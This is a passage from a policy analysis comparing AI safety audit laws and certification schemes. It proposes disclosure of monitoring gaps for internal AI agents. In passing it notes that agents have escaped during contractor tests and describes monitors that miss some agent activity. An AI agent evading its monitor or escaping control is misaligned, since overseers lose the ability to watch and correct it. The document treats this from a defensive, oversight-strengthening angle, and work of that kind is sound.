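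None of these rules requires an assessment of a developer's total assurance, though the FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessment comes close. Illinois's rule covers many topics but mainly requires a check of whether the company has done what it said it would do.

| Rule | What it examines | Yardstick | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | One part: compliance and the controls behind it | Mostly the developer's own framework | A redacted report appears; the attorney general can seek penalties |
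| California SB 813 | One part, and only if the developer volunteers | The verifier's methods, under criteria the state sets | No automatic penalty |
| California AB 1405 | One part: controls for complying with state law | State law, including the developer's adherence to its own protocols | The auditor recommends fixes to the company |
| New York RAISE Act | One part: the framework and disclosures, without an audit | The developer's own framework | The attorney general can sue |
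| EU code, Appendix 3.5 | One part: a model's dangerous capabilities and behaviour | The code's rules for testing; largely the developer's own limits on risk | The developer reconsiders the risk; the Commission can intervene |
| White House Accord | Several parts: controls, an outside audit and a board committee | No binding standard | No legal penalty |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | One part: compliance | The developer's own framework, which must meet a federal minimum | The auditor reports the failure |
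| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Most parts, for the largest developers | Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk | The developer may have to make changes, under rules the department would write |

### A weak framework, followed perfectly

Suppose a developer's framework covers all ten Illinois topics. In it, the developer promises to monitor 10% of what its internal agents do, to consult outsiders "where appropriate", and to treat a model as dangerous only if it can shut down a national power grid without help. The developer keeps every promise. It monitors exactly 10% of agent activity, decides that no outside consultation is appropriate, and finds that its latest model can't shut down a power grid without help. If the other figures are the same as in the earlier agent monitor example, this monitoring would stop about 8% of harmful actions.

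An Illinois auditor would probably have to report substantial compliance. The Act specifies which subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum share of agents to monitor and no level at which a model counts as dangerous. A conscientious auditor could still criticise the framework, but the developer wouldn't have violated the Act by having it. But if the developer told customers that its agents were firmly under control, the attorney general could accuse it of making a misleading statement about risk.

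The company would pass in New York too, because it has published a framework and follows it. An auditor under AB 1405 might also conclude that the company had followed its own protocols. A verifier under SB 813 could decide that the safeguards were poor, but a developer that expected this could decline to hire one. Under the accord, the outcome would depend on what the company asked its auditor to examine.

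The developer would have more trouble in Europe. Unless an exception applied, it couldn't use the words "where appropriate" to avoid outside evaluators, and those evaluators might show that the model could do serious damage well short of shutting down a power grid. But they would be testing the model, and Appendix 3.5 alone wouldn't require anyone outside the company to check how many internal agents it monitored.

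Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would pass the annual audit if its framework met the federal minimum, which doesn't exist yet. If it were large enough to need a verifier, it would probably fail the adequacy assessment. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says verifiers would judge whether a framework is adequate "when followed properly". The other audits don't assess this. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner commentary that backed an earlier draft of the bill, compares this sort of verification to a crash test.

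Even the adequacy assessment could allow a lot of risk. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If verifiers compared only expected benefits with expected losses, a model with expected benefits of $50 billion could pass with almost a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, since 0.05 × $1 trillion is $50 billion. The department could prevent this by also capping the chance of catastrophe, whatever the benefits.

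Rules that punish developers only for breaking their own promises can also weaken frameworks. A company that promises to monitor every agent and reaches 94% may owe Illinois a penalty, while one that promises to monitor 10% and does so owes nothing. The more ambitious company therefore has a reason to lower its promise, which it could do in Illinois as long as it published a justification within 30 days.

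Some frameworks already use flexible wording about outsiders. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible", and Anthropic and Google DeepMind use the phrase "as appropriate". This doesn't make their frameworks weak overall, and some flexibility is sensible while evaluators are scarce. But if one of these companies used no outside evaluators all year, an auditor may be unable to call it a breach. Legislators could fix this by setting a modest minimum in law and letting developers state more ambitious goals separately, without a penalty for narrowly missing them.

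### Legal credit for certified developers

Supporters of voluntary certification want developers that pass to have an advantage in court. Without one, they argue, careful companies will have audit costs that careless ones avoid. Some legal protection might also encourage developers to look for flaws they would otherwise prefer not to know about. Critics reply that the protection disadvantages people the developer has harmed, who had no say in choosing the certifier.

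California legislators tried three versions of this idea in SB 813. In an early draft, a developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that the model was certified when the harm occurred. A later draft replaced this complete defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit performed under a recognised standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury can count the audit in the developer's favour and still find the developer careless.

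An invented example shows why both sides are partly right. Suppose a developer's agents have a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million in damage, and the victims would have a 60% chance of winning in court. The developer's expected annual legal bill is 0.01 × $500 million × 0.6 = $3 million. It can buy a better monitor that halves the chance of damage, a certificate that cuts the victims' chance of winning to 10%, or both. Each costs $1 million.

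| The developer buys | Yearly cost to the developer, including expected legal bills | Expected damage to others, before compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3 million | $5 million |
| The better monitor | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| The certificate | $1.5 million | $5 million |
| Both | $2.25 million | $2.5 million |

If no certificate is available, the developer saves money by buying the better monitor. The critics fear the case where it can get a certificate without improving the monitor. It then saves even more by buying only the certificate, and the expected damage doubles. But if the certifier refuses to approve the old monitor, buying both is cheapest. The public is then as safe as it would be without certification, and someone outside the company has checked the monitor. Strong legal credit is therefore reasonable only if the certifier tests the safeguards that matter and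 is free to refuse approval.

Courts have long decided how much credit to give companies that meet a standard. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court said a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A certificate that reflected only common practice among AI developers could likewise leave out sensible precautions that the industry had been slow to adopt.

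The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval of a heart catheter barred a patient from suing its maker under state law over the device's safety. The approval came from a public agency that spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application of this kind. An AI developer that picked and paid its own certifier would have a much weaker claim to similar protection.

The final wording of SB 813 is a sensible compromise for now. If legislators later want to offer more, they could tie the credit to the specific claim the auditor tested. A certificate for the agent monitor might help a developer accused of failing to monitor an agent, but it should not help one whose model is accused of helping someone make a weapon. The credit should also lapse when the developer makes an important change. Legislators could also reward certified developers without taking anything from victims,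 such as by preferring them for government contracts.

### What a whole-assurance disclosure could require

None of the existing rules requires a developer to show in one place who has checked each of its safety claims. A legislature could require this without creating a new kind of auditor. The disclosure would be an assurance map with a few additions. An entry for the invented developer's claim that it monitors all its internal agents might look like this.

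| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The monitor covers every internal agent, except those in tests that contractors run |
| Who checked it | Staff in March, against the company's register; an outside evaluator in April, against computing records |
| Reliance on others' work | The evaluator accepted the company's word that the computing records were complete |
| Refused access | The company declined to provide the contractors' logs, citing confidentiality |
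| Unresolved findings | The monitor's logs lacked 14 of the 300 agent jobs that the evaluator sampled; fix due June 30 |
| Responsible executive | The head of research infrastructure, by name |

The claim isn't quite true, because the monitor missed nearly 5% of the sample. The exception for contractors' tests is also worrying, because agents have escaped during such tests before.

The entry on reliance prevents double counting. If an outside evaluator only reads a contractor's test results and agrees with them, the developer should report one test and one review of it. The outside evaluator, not the developer, should write the entry on refused access. AB 1405 already requires auditors to tell the company about important gaps in their access, so making that part public would take only a small change.

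A finding should stay on the list until someone outside the team that fixed it confirms that the fix works. Each entry should show when the developer first learned of the flaw, because readers should judge a company differently if a flaw has gone unresolved for eleven months than if it was found last week. The responsible executive would sign the entry. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, US law required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports personally, with criminal penalties for knowingly certifying false ones. Legislators might start with milder rules for AI, for example by applying Illinois's ban on misleading statements about risk to the signed disclosure.

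A law could set a minimum list to stop developers from leaving out awkward claims. The ten topics in the Illinois Act would be a good start, since they include security, internal use and incident handling. Developers could update the list every quarter and after any serious incident. Illinois will already expect large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, unless they agree on another schedule, so developers could make the regular updates at the same time.

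Publishing every gap would help attackers. The board and the regulator should receive the full list, while the public version leaves out details they could exploit, such as which agents escape the monitor. The public version should still show that a finding exists, how serious it is and when the developer expects to fix it. Plaintiffs might quote the list in court, but a record of prompt repairs would also help the developer's defence.

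A regulator would need random re-checks, as in Gujarat, and the power to act on what it learned to keep the form from becoming more paperwork. The form would require the developer that perfectly followed its weak framework to disclose that it monitored only 10% of its agents' activity. Customers might leave, or they might not care enough to switch, since many of the people an escaped agent could harm aren't customers.
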